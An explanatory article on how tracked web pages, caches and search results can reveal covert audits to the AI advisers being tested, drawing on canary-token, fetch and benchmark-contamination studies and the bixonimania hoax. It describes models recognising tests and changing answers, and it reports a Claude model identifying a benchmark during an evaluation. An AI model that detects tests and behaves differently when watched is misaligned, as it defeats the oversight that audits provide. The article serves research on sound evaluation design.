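# How tracked web pages can reveal a covert test to the AI adviser being tested, and what that does to the result

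## What a sting measures and where the adviser can meet its endpoints

A sting on an AI adviser is a covert test in which a tester poses as an ordinary user and asks an AI model or chatbot product (the adviser) for guidance. It measures how often the adviser gives confident false guidance, meaning wrong advice with no warning that it may be wrong. For example, Podqi, an intellectual-property protection firm, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity shopping questions, such as which websites sell a given brand. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when an answer included a risky site, the chatbot endorsed it 57% of the time and advised against it 9% of the time.

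Economists used this method before chatbots existed and call it an audit study. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to meet financial advisers with prepared investment portfolios. The advisers pushed higher-fee funds even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. They would have been unlikely to do this if they had known the client was collecting data for a study. Chatbot testers also pose as ordinary users. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate set up three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States, each with its own persona. In a study with CNN, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys to ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

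Blinding means keeping the adviser from knowing that a study is under way. A sting needs it because researchers want to estimate a rate for real users, such as the share of answers that contain confident false guidance, but can measure it only in their own conversations. The two rates match only if the adviser treats testers like everyone else. If an adviser that suspects a test adds caveats or checks an address a second time, the measured rate drops while real users get the same bad advice as before. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model takes less care when it treats the user as fictional. A bank employee rarely looks up a walk-in customer during a meeting, but an AI adviser with a search tool can look up a user in seconds, and its training data may include pages about the study.

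The more realistic a sting is, the harder it is to keep the adviser blind to it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,536 answers to product questions from Google's AI Overviews and from ChatGPT and Gemini, each used both as a consumer chatbot and through its API (the interface that developers' programs use). It concluded that API answers cannot substitute for what consumers see, so a sting should use the consumer product. But that product often has web search and a memory of past chats switched on, and either could let the adviser find out about the study.

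### Why researchers add endpoints

A transcript shows what the adviser said but little of what the user did next. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) opens with a user who asks for an inexpensive hotel near an opera house, gets a name, and replies that it is too expensive. The exchange does not show that the assistant caused or prevented a purchase. The study therefore counts an absent reaction as unobserved, not as failed or successful persuasion.

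Researchers can ask people instead. In a July 2026 survey that the same paper cites, 57.51% of US adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rate on a seven-point scale whether they plan to act on at least some of the advice they received. However, people may misremember what they did or not do what they plan.

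An instrumented endpoint is a web page, link, download or phone number that the researchers run and that logs each contact. It lets them measure uptake (a user acting on the advice) through a harmless substitute. For example, they can record a user opening a tracked link instead of typing card details into a fraudulent shop. Podqi's figures show how often three chatbots pointed to risky sites but not how many shoppers went there, and the harm depends on both.

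An endpoint usually sits on the public web, where the adviser's own systems and other machines can find it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) put 20 fictitious websites online, and each drew an average of 592 distinct visitors, mostly bots. A raw visit count therefore does not measure uptake by itself.

### An invented example: the refund sting

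No one has run the following sting. It is an invented example, with a persona named Marta.

1. The researchers ask the adviser many times where to claim a refund from a large airline. They collect the web addresses in its answers, pick a wrong one that nobody owns, register it, and put up a harmless page that counts visits.
2. A tester writes to the adviser as Marta. The airline has cancelled her flight, her rent is due on Friday, and she needs the money back fast. Where should she go?
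3. The adviser answers, either from memory or after looking things up. It may name the researchers' address. If it does so without a warning, the answer counts as confident false guidance.
4. In some versions Marta writes back, pastes the address and asks whether it is the right one.
5. A volunteer who knows only Marta's situation reads the answer and does whatever seems sensible. If the volunteer opens the address, the researchers count that visit as uptake.

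Step 1 needs an adviser that names websites nobody has registered, and models often do this. In June 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described putting 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, cheap models. Of the 2.1 million addresses that came back, 37% did not exist. Unit 42 counted about 250,000 unregistered domains among them. That count is hard to reconcile with the team's own breakdown, in which only some 88,000 of the nonexistent addresses had an unregistered root domain, but either number would give a researcher plenty to choose from. The 37% doesn't show how often Marta would meet invented addresses, because the team wrote its prompts to provoke them. Netcraft's older *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a plainer test, which asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 hostnames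 in its answers, 34% did not belong to the brand, and most of those were unregistered, parked or inactive.

Unit 42 also noted that both models were released before anyone had registered the malicious domains in its data. The models generated the names from their own language patterns, not from contact with the sites. So when the adviser names the researchers' address at step 3, that is not evidence that it has seen the page.

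### How text from the web reaches an adviser

Web text can enter an answer through training data. Developers collect large parts of the web and use them to train the model, which retains some of what it learns. Training data ends at a cutoff date, so text published later can't enter an answer this way.

For newer material, the adviser retrieves web pages in one of two ways. Its search tool can return an indexed copy, which is a version of the page stored earlier by a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically). Or its system can make a live fetch, requesting the page while composing the answer. Seiden and colleagues give the example of a woman called Alice who names her favourite ice cream on her personal website. When someone later asks a chatbot about Alice, it may use a copy made before the question or request her page on the spot. Either way, the page's text goes into the model's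 working context alongside the question.

Users can also paste a link, but the system may still read a stored copy of the page instead of the live one. According to Google's *URL context* documentation, the Gemini tool first tries a stored copy and fetches the live page only if the index has none, for example because the page is very new. Amazon's cloud service by default answers both searches and page requests from a snapshot that it hosts itself, according to AWS's *Web search*.

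A server log is therefore an unreliable record of whether an adviser has read a page. It records the name that each visiting program gives in a text called the User-Agent, and the large developers use different names for different jobs. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, OpenAI's GPTBot gathers training data, OAI-SearchBot builds the search index and ChatGPT-User fetches pages on demand. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists three matching bots for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. But an adviser that reads an indexed copy adds no line to the log, and an index crawler adds one even if no adviser ever reads the page. Some systems also present themselves as ordinary browsers, which makes them hard to tell from Marta's volunteer. Taking the page down afterwards may not stop chatbots from using its text. Of the 18 chatbots that returned text from Seiden and colleagues'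 sites, 12 kept doing so both when the sites were offline and when they barred all bots.

### Four routes to the endpoint

Marta's own message may contain the address. This happens at step 4 of the refund sting, and would happen at step 2 in a version that opened with a link. The researchers control this route completely. It is also the surest way to expose the model to the address, because the address is in the model's input whether or not anything opens it.

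To tell conversations apart, researchers may give each one a unique web address with a tracking code at the end. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. OpenAI built the rule to stop attackers from sending out private data inside a link, but an address with a one-off tracking code also fails the check. If Marta pasted such a link, ChatGPT would probably see the address but not the page, and an unplanned security warning might appear in the conversation.

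The adviser may also fetch the page, at step 3 to check an address or at step 4 because Marta pasted it. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, Claude can fetch addresses that appeared in the user's messages or in earlier tool results such as searches, but not addresses it made up. If Claude invents the refund address at step 3, the tool cannot open it until Marta pastes the same address back at step 4. A harmless-looking follow-up question would thus expose the adviser to the page. These rules are for a developer tool, and the consumer app may behave differently. Researchers cannot count on robots.txt, the file in which a site owner asks automated visitors to stay away, to prevent these fetches. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording under which ChatGPT-User followed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation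 with significant policy changes*.

At step 3, a search may return the endpoint or a page about the study. This is called search-time contamination, which means that test material reaches a model through its web search during the test. The page could be a published study plan, a call for volunteers or a news story, and it would reveal more than the endpoint because it explains what the endpoint is for. Researchers also have good ethical reasons to state on the endpoint that it belongs to a study, and an adviser that reads the page gets the same notice as a human visitor. Exposure through search will vary between conversations, even with identical questions. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's developer guide to its search tool, the model normally chooses whether to search, and OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a result and look for text inside it.

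The last route is training, which happens before Marta writes anything at step 2. Researchers can often rule this route out for the endpoint page by comparing dates, as Unit 42 did. A page that went up last week cannot be in the training data of a model that came out last month. The risk grows when a sting runs for many months, when researchers repeat it on a newer model, or when they publish early results that include the address. The test conversations could also become training data if the provider trains on users' chats, and a saved chat history could show the adviser that the same account has asked about the same refund before. Seiden and colleagues switched off both model training and chat history wherever the chatbots allowed it.

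### Who has to touch the endpoint

Covert tests differ widely in how likely the adviser is to meet an endpoint, and many have no endpoint at all. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), simulated users with set profiles talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns, and the researchers judged only the conversations.

The safest stings that measure uptake are those in which only a human contacts the endpoint, after the conversation has ended. The tester asks Marta's question and closes the chat. A volunteer then reads the saved answer on the researchers' page, where every place the adviser recommended appears as a link that counts clicks. The counting address never enters the conversation, so the adviser cannot paste, name or fetch it. A page about the study could still turn up in search results or training data, but researchers can keep the study private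 until it is over.

Other designs work only if the adviser reads what the researchers planted. The marketing agency Fractl made up a company and placed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results, so every run exposed the model to the fake company. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*.

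The refund sting lies between these. The adviser has to name the address, but it can do that from memory without loading the page. If it names the address too rarely, researchers may want to submit the page to search engines, but then the adviser could find the page through search in every later conversation.

### Exposure, recognition and a changed answer

Exposure happens when the endpoint's address, its text or a description of the study reaches the model. Recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, happens when the model infers that it is probably being tested. A changed answer is one that differs from what a real user with the same question would have received. These three are easy to conflate, but none of them guarantees another.

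An adviser might retrieve the refund page among a dozen search results and see nothing unusual in it. It might suspect a test without seeing the page, because the cancelled flight and the rent due on Friday seem scripted. It might note in its reasoning that Marta is probably a tester and still give her the same wrong address. The page can also change the answer without the adviser recognising the test. For example, the adviser might open the page at step 4, see that it does not belong to the airline, and tell Marta so. The adviser is still blind to the test, but the endpoint has altered the result, because the page did not exist until the researchers registered its address.

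In Fractl's experiment, one model, Claude Fable 5, consistently identified the invented company as unverifiable and explained why it was leaving the company out. Careful vetting would produce that answer, but so would a suspicion that somebody had planted the company as a test, so the answers alone cannot establish the reason.

Exposure, recognition and a changed answer each need different evidence. Server logs and planted text provide evidence of exposure. Researchers can look for recognition in the model's answer or visible reasoning, but this verbalised awareness gives only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test and not mention it. To detect a changed answer, they have to ask the same question with and without the suspicious cue and compare the answers. A log might show the adviser fetching the refund page in one conversation out of ten. The share of spoiled answers could still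 be close to zero if the model ignored the page, or higher than a tenth if it had also been reading indexed copies that the log never recorded.

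## Evidence from browsing records: what advisers fetch and what they find

A server log lists visits and a transcript contains an answer, but neither shows which visit led to the answer. If the refund page has had 500 visitors and the adviser then repeats a phrase from it, any of the 500 could have passed the phrase on. Seiden and colleagues addressed this problem by showing each visitor a different page.

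The researchers bought 20 .com domains with no recent registration history and made each one about an invented person or company. One pilot page described a surrealist painter. The server filled ten gaps in each page with random words for each new visitor. These words were the canary tokens, pieces of text that only one visitor receives. Google's crawler might read that the painter grew up in one made-up town, and OpenAI's crawler that she grew up in another. The server treated requests with the same User-Agent and network as coming from one visitor, and it showed returning visitors the same words.

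The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and waited two months. In March and April 2026 they asked 22 chatbots about every site. The first prompt named the person or company, told the chatbot to search the internet, and asked one question per token. A second prompt in the same chat asked about other versions of the site, to bring out text that other crawlers had collected. If a chatbot named the town that only Google's crawler had seen, it had probably got the text through Google.

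A chatbot could also guess a token by luck. Each token came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of guessing two particular tokens from one particular visitor is about one in a million. The matching rule therefore required at least two tokens from the same visitor. The chance of matching any visitor is higher, because ten tokens make 45 pairs and an average site had 592 visitors. With the smallest pool the study used (4,761 values), a chatbot that guessed all ten tokens at random from the pools would match some visitor about once in 850 tries. That is still rare, and a chatbot that makes up a town has no particular reason to pick one from the researchers' list.

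The researchers also threw out doubtful tokens, such as numbers that a chatbot might produce anyway and words that the server had accidentally given to two visitors. In the first round this removed 928 of 2,325 tokens.

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned usable tokens. The other four (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) often replied that they could find no such person or company. A missing token is weaker evidence than a match, because a chatbot can read a page without repeating its tokens.

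Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. The search engine often belonged to a different company from the chatbot. For example, Claude's text came through Brave, and some of Perplexity's came through Google. Six chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) returned text that the sites had served to visitors with ordinary browser User-Agents. Kimi's text matched so many browser names that the researchers think the chatbot rotates through a list of them.

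These results don't give a rate of exposure for a sting, because the prompts named the invented person or company and asked the chatbot to report what the site said about itself, even if nothing else on the web confirmed it. Marta only asks where to get her money back. The study does show that a page on a new, obscure domain can reach most chatbots when someone asks for it by name, and it shows the route the page takes.

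### Machine visits that look like human clicks

Newer measurements show how easily an adviser's own visits could be mistaken for volunteers' clicks and inflate uptake. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two websites from September to November 2026 and asked AI services questions about pages on them. They put a separate tag in every address they handed out, so they could tell which service had caused a request regardless of the name on the request.

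The fetchers of OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves and typically sent one request per question. The fetcher of xAI, which makes Grok, presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac and sent a median of six requests per question. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 internet addresses on about 1,260 networks. The researchers looked up the networks behind 100 of these requests by hand and found that 62 belonged to internet or phone providers, not hosting companies. Removing known bots and data-centre traffic from a log would therefore leave most of these visits in.

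Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser of this kind names the researchers' refund address in 200 conversations. Volunteers open the address in 30 of them, so true uptake is 15%. The adviser opens it in 40, to check it. If the two are independent, both happen in 6 conversations, so the log has at least one visit for 30 + 40 − 6 = 64 conversations, and measured uptake is 32%. In general, if people open the address in a share *h* of conversations and the adviser opens it in a share *m*, measured uptake is *h* + *m* − *hm*. The error is largest when few people click. If no volunteer had opened the address, measured uptake would still have been 20%.

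Counting raw requests would be worse, because at six requests per check, the same 200 conversations would produce about 270 requests, only 30 of them from people.

One possible filter counts only visitors that run the page's JavaScript, the code a browser executes after loading a page. Chen and colleagues hid codes in scripts and found no sign that the fetchers behind the OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI programming interfaces ran them. Even xAI's fetcher, whose requests were labelled as coming from a browser, never requested the script file a real browser would have loaded. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically collect pages with simple requests that run no scripts. A script-based counter would therefore miss these visits but still count people using ordinary browsers.

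It would not exclude AI agents that operate a real browser. Fayolle and colleagues sent six such agents to test sites, among them ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and also visited the sites by hand and with older automation tools. They then trained a classifier to say which tool, or whether a human, had made each of 1,370 visits:

| Information given to the classifier | Share of visits it labelled correctly |
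|---|---|
| Internet address and network provider | 60% |
| Technical details of the encrypted connection | 45% |
| Browser characteristics, such as screen size and number of processor cores | 93% |
| All of these together | 99% |

Agents running on the researchers' own computers were hard to tell from people by network information alone, since both used the same connection. The 99% figure is probably optimistic for a covert test, because all the human visits came from two Linux machines, while volunteers would use many kinds of phone and computer.

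Links can also carry a clue. In an example session that Seiden and colleagues print, the citations in ChatGPT's answer end in a tag that names OpenAI as the source, and the site receives this tag when a person clicks the citation. But standard marketing tags are an unreliable way to tell conversations apart. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher removes some of them before it requests the page, and treats an address with an added source tag as a page it already has. The fetcher did not remove tags whose names it did not recognise.

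Even a perfect way of telling people from machines would not always show whether a user had acted on the advice. If Marta tells a browser agent to claim the refund, and the agent opens the page and fills in the form, she has acted on the advice, although only a machine visited. But the adviser might open the same page just to check whether it is genuine, in which case no one has acted on the advice. Uptake depends on who decided to make the visit and why, which can't be determined from a User-Agent or a screen size.

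### Copies that outlast the page

The canary study suggests that taking down a tracked page midway through a covert test would not restore the blinding once the adviser has read it. The team took ten sites offline and added a robots.txt file barring bots to the other ten, then repeated its questions after one week and again after two. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept using text from both groups of sites.

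Among the exceptions, Granite, Llama and Nova returned nothing from sites that were offline, but did return text from sites that only asked bots to stay away. We would expect this if these chatbots need a working page and a new robots.txt file has little effect on them. Duck.ai stopped returning text in both cases. Seiden and colleagues followed the offline sites for no more than two weeks, so the result doesn't show how long copies last. They also added the robots.txt file only after crawlers had copied the pages, so they did not test sites that barred bots from the first day.

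Using robots.txt to bar bots from the first day would once have been more promising. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that the built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta requested robots.txt and did not fetch a page that it disallowed. By autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues saw only Anthropic's fetcher request the file. They saw no request for it from OpenAI's fetcher, and none that they could attribute to xAI's.

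Like search engines' indexes, the tools that fetch pages on demand keep copies of them, and they share these copies between customers. To show this, Chen and colleagues had one user ask about a page and then a different user ask for another code on the same page. If the second answer was right and no new request had reached the server, the service must have reused the first user's copy.

This happened in every completed trial with the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app shared pages between separate logins in all three runs, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini reused a page only within one login. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

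In a sting, therefore, conversations on different accounts are not independent. When a tester pastes the refund address at step 4, the service can store a copy of the page. The adviser can then use that copy in another tester's conversation an hour later without adding a line to the log. The log can therefore miss some readings of the page, in addition to overcounting clicks.

The copies last for different lengths of time. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's interface began to give updated answers after about half an hour, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. A new visit in the log did not guarantee an updated answer, since about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers were still out of date after its fetcher had collected the new version. When the team asked about 90 busy public homepages, Anthropic's copy was over an hour old for 65% of the answers and over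 a week old for 7%. So if the refund page reveals the study, advisers may keep using that version for some time after the researchers rewrite it.

A website can ask visitors not to store a page, but this helps little. OpenAI and xAI behaved the same under all 19 storage instructions that Chen and colleagues tried. Anthropic began to follow the strictest instruction on 17 October 2026, midway through the study, and followed it only partly on a public site.

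The services also cache failures. Anthropic's tool kept reporting a page as broken for up to about 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it, which was as long as they watched. If the refund page is down for a minute when the first tester's question triggers a fetch, Claude might tell later testers that the site doesn't work. That would be a useful warning to Marta, but it wouldn't show how good Claude's advice is.

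Giving each conversation its own address reduces the sharing, because all three services treated an address with a new, arbitrary tag as a separate page. In these tests, the ChatGPT app read newly created pages when a researcher entered the address in the question, even though OpenAI has a published rule against automatically opening addresses that no web index has recorded. The rule may work differently when the user supplies the link.

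### What a fetched page can disclose

Seiden et al. and Chen et al. tested whether text from a page reached a chatbot's answer, not whether the chatbot noticed that the page belonged to a study. Chen et al. hardly disguised their pages, which consisted of filler text and codes, and one of their domains had "agentfetchlab" in its name. The services still read out the codes, but the request was harmless, so a model that had recognised the test would have had no reason to refuse. Any argument about what a page gives away must therefore rest mostly on what a reader could infer from it, and the measurements settle only some of the steps.

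The domain name in the refund sting reveals little about the test because the adviser proposed it, but a name that included a university or the word "study" would reveal a lot. The page's text does not show the domain's age, so the adviser would have to look up the registration or guess from a search that finds nothing else about the site. All 20 domains in the canary study were new, and most chatbots still repeated what the sites said, though the prompts had asked them to. Chen and colleagues point out that services may treat established sites differently from new domains like theirs, but they could not test this, and the refund sting did not compare old and new domains either.

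A tracked link may also send the visitor through a click-counting service before the real page loads. If the adviser sees the address of a well-known service of this kind, it can infer that someone is counting visits. This is weak evidence of a test, because shops and newsletters count visits too. Researchers have measured how many redirects the fetchers follow. Given an endless series, OpenAI's fetcher followed one and Anthropic's followed nine. A link with two redirects may therefore never lead ChatGPT to the real page, even though it works for Claude and for a person. The tests used the researchers' own redirects, not a commercial tracking service, and did not examine how the models interpreted them.

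A research notice is the most explicit item, but whether the adviser reads it depends partly on how the page delivers it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the models received text in the ordinary body of the page but not text inserted by a script. Marta's volunteer would therefore see a notice that appears through JavaScript, but the fetchers in those tests would miss it. The result doesn't cover browser agents or the crawlers that build search indexes, some of which may run scripts.

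Links to a tracked page can be as revealing as the page itself. Seiden and colleagues placed hidden links to all 20 of their sites on three personal websites and a research lab's website to help crawlers find them. Visitors to the lab's site would not have seen the links, but a program reading the page's code could. An adviser that came across the lab's page could therefore connect an apparently ordinary painter with a group that studies web crawlers. The team did not report whether any chatbot made this connection. The same technique would be risky in a sting, where the adviser must not know who runs the site.

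Thin content is harder to judge. A real refund page has forms, contact details and legal terms, while a page that only counts visits may have a single line. If scripts build most of the page, the adviser sees even less than a person would, because the fetcher receives only what is there before the scripts run. The adviser might take an almost empty page for a test, but it could just as well take it for an abandoned domain or a scam. Any of these would be a good reason to warn Marta. Researchers who saw the warning could not tell which of them had prompted it, or whether the adviser would have given the same warning about a fraudster's more convincing page.

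### What search agents find during a test

The evidence so far comes from websites and their logs. Some AI systems also record their searches, and these records show what the systems came across during a test. Most of the work on search-time contamination draws on such records, and it concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models.

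In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search and read repeatedly before answering. The main one was Tongyi Deep Research, whose searches, opened pages and reasoning can be inspected. The team gave it 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and looked for three types of leakage.

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark, such as a site that hosts datasets or a page with the benchmark's name in its address. The agent need not have opened it.
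- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording, or very specific background to it, but not the answer. The team measured this by finding the longest stretch of text that the page and the question have in common.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer. Another AI model judged this, and people checked samples of its judgments. On one benchmark, about 95% of the cases it flagged were real. On another, it found 83% of the cases that people had found.

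The first and the last type differ greatly in frequency, as one can work out from the study's counts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address in the search results | Agent opened a page with question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 30% | 8% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry part) | 149 | 48% | 2% |
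| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3% |

The measure in the third column only compares addresses with a list of patterns, so the high numbers do not mean that the agent noticed a test in a third or more of its searches. Some of the patterns are specific, such as the names of the benchmarks, but the list also has everyday words like "question", "quiz" and "test", so a page about a blood test could match. Wang and colleagues interpret a match as a sign that the agent's search has turned towards benchmark material. That is a strong claim, since the search engine chose the results and the agent may have ignored them. The measure also doesn't check the agent's reasoning for any statement that it was being tested.

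Suspicious addresses also had no consistent relation to performance. The agent did better on questions with such an address in four of the benchmarks and worse in the other two. One of those two was MedQA, where it answered 88% of those questions correctly, against 93% of the rest.

On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it opened a page containing the answer and 90% of the time afterwards. The first figure is low partly because the team counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer. In a statistical model that accounts for timing, an agent that had seen the answer was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach the correct one at any given step, depending on the benchmark. For one of the six benchmarks, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

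The study's main claim is that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, a figure from the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the difference of 4 percentage points between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions without a suspicious address (20.8%). That difference can be attributed to contamination only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, which Wang and colleagues say they assume. The agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points. The rest would have to come from weaker hints or from the questions without suspicious addresses being harder.

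Commercial systems can come across answers far more often. Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it already knew nearly all the answers, and even very frequent exposure could hardly change its score. In this case, how often the system visited pages with answers would be a poor guide to the size of the error in its score.

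Step Deep Research visited such pages for 9 of the 100 questions, while Valyu, which relies more on selected professional sources, visited them for none. But when the team switched to PubMedQA, a benchmark made from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, which Valyu can search, Valyu found leaked material for well over half of 100 questions (the paper gives both 65% and 78%). So whether a test leaks depends less on how selective the search tool is than on whether it covers the place where the test material is.

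The problem also occurs outside medicine. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in November 2025 that agents with internet access had found published solutions during its coding and security tests, though only in a few cases. In March 2026, a Claude model searching the web during a test inferred that it was being evaluated and identified the benchmark, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, an AI-generated incident summary.

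### How a study page could leak in the same way

Many researchers preregister their studies, meaning that they deposit a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data, so that they can't change their hypotheses afterwards. A public plan for a sting is like a benchmark on a dataset site, and each of the three types of leakage has an equivalent. The adviser's search results might include the address of a registry entry with a title like "Covert audit of refund advice by AI chatbots". The adviser might open a page containing Marta's script. Or it might open the full plan, which includes the details that the researchers own the refund address and will count any answer that recommends it without a warning as confident false guidance. This argument is an analogy, because Wang and colleagues studied benchmark questions, not study plans.

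As with benchmarks, the leak would usually inflate the system's result. An adviser that reads the plan knows which address to avoid, so it looks safer than it is for real users, who ask about addresses that aren't in any plan.

How likely this is depends on how closely the adviser's search matches the plan. Benchmark questions are long and distinctive, and websites copy them word for word, so searching for a question's wording tends to turn up the question itself. Marta's first message is about airline refunds, which thousands of ordinary pages cover, so a search based on it is less likely to turn up a registry entry. The agents in the benchmark study were also unusually thorough, averaging 6 to 16 steps per question, while a chatbot might answer Marta after one search or none.

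The risk is much greater at step 4, when Marta pastes the address and asks whether it is the right one. A careful adviser would search for the domain name. If the researchers have published it in a registered plan, an ethics document or a list of links on their lab's website, that page could be the first result, because hardly any other page will contain the name.

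## Evidence from field experiments: invented facts and placeholder packages on the open web

At least two people have planted false material on the open web, watched chatbots repeat it, and then publicly disclosed what they had done. Unlike search records, their experiments make it possible to compare how advisers treat planted material before and after the public learns that it was planted. Security researchers have also registered software packages under names that models had made up, and the refund sting does something similar with a web address.

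### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into chatbots. She chose a name that any doctor should recognize as fake, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

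The first traces of bixonimania were two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, one of them dated 16 March. On 13 April, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

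The hoax became famous for two fake papers full of jokes, but neither was online on 13 April. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not passed peer review, on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May. The papers therefore can't have misled Copilot on 13 April, although the summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) gives the impression that they misled the chatbots. Copilot either found the blog posts or improvised from the name in the question.

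A chatbot may have improvised the phrase "intriguing and relatively rare", which would fit almost any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the planted text had reached a chatbot, because a chatbot would be unlikely to name blue light as the cause by chance, unless the question had already mentioned screens. The experimenters could have settled this by asking the same chatbots about a second invented disease that nobody had written about and counting how often they described it anyway. None of the published accounts mentions such a control.

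Both papers contain clear signs that they are invented. The results section of the first includes the remark that "this entire paper is made up", and one item in its reference list is labelled "Fictional Reference". The authors thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second paper describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". Both papers list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as their funder.

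The abstracts contain none of these admissions. A specialist might notice that both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, or that the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But a search tool may give the model only a short extract of a page, so a chatbot could have seen text from either abstract without seeing any admission. The experiment therefore doesn't show that chatbots read "this entire paper is made up" and still suggested the disease.

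According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, an AI tool told users that the disease affected one in 90,000 people, a figure from the first paper. The figure worked as an accidental canary token, because its appearance in the answer shows that the paper's text, or a copy of it, had reached the tool. But the figure is in the abstract and is part of the hoax's story, so it doesn't show how much other text had reached it.

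Osmanovic Thunström also tested whether chatbots would suggest bixonimania to someone who only described symptoms. She told Scientific American that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had denied being in pain, said she spent a lot of time in front of screens, and mentioned that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. A covert test would have to report conversations like this separately from those in which a patient asks one question, because the tester's replies steered the chatbot.

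She explained the results mainly through training data, in particular Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use. Live search fits the dates better, at least for Copilot, because only 28 days passed between the 16 March post and the 13 April answer, and developers usually need months to train a model on new text and release it. Later answers could have come from either training data or live search.

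While the fake papers were online, three dermatologists in India cited one of them in an article in the journal Cureus, which described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more confident in the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. Nobody measured that effect, but it is plausible, since the article did not repeat the preprint's jokes and a chatbot that found only the article would not have seen them.

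The form of a text also affects whether models accept it. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a 2026 study, Omar and colleagues put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models and found that safety filters could not reliably separate true from invented claims written in familiar clinical language. To Vima reports that Omar also says models are more likely to accept false information when it resembles a medical study than when it resembles a social media post. Results from a fake paper may therefore overstate how readily an adviser would trust a bare refund page.

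### What the chatbots said after the disclosure

Cureus retracted the dermatologists' article on 30 March 2026, after Nature had contacted the journal. It gave as its reason three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and noted that the authors disagree with the decision (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*). Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second paper (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024, *Bixonimania*), whose three named authors are invented, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server also took down the first paper.

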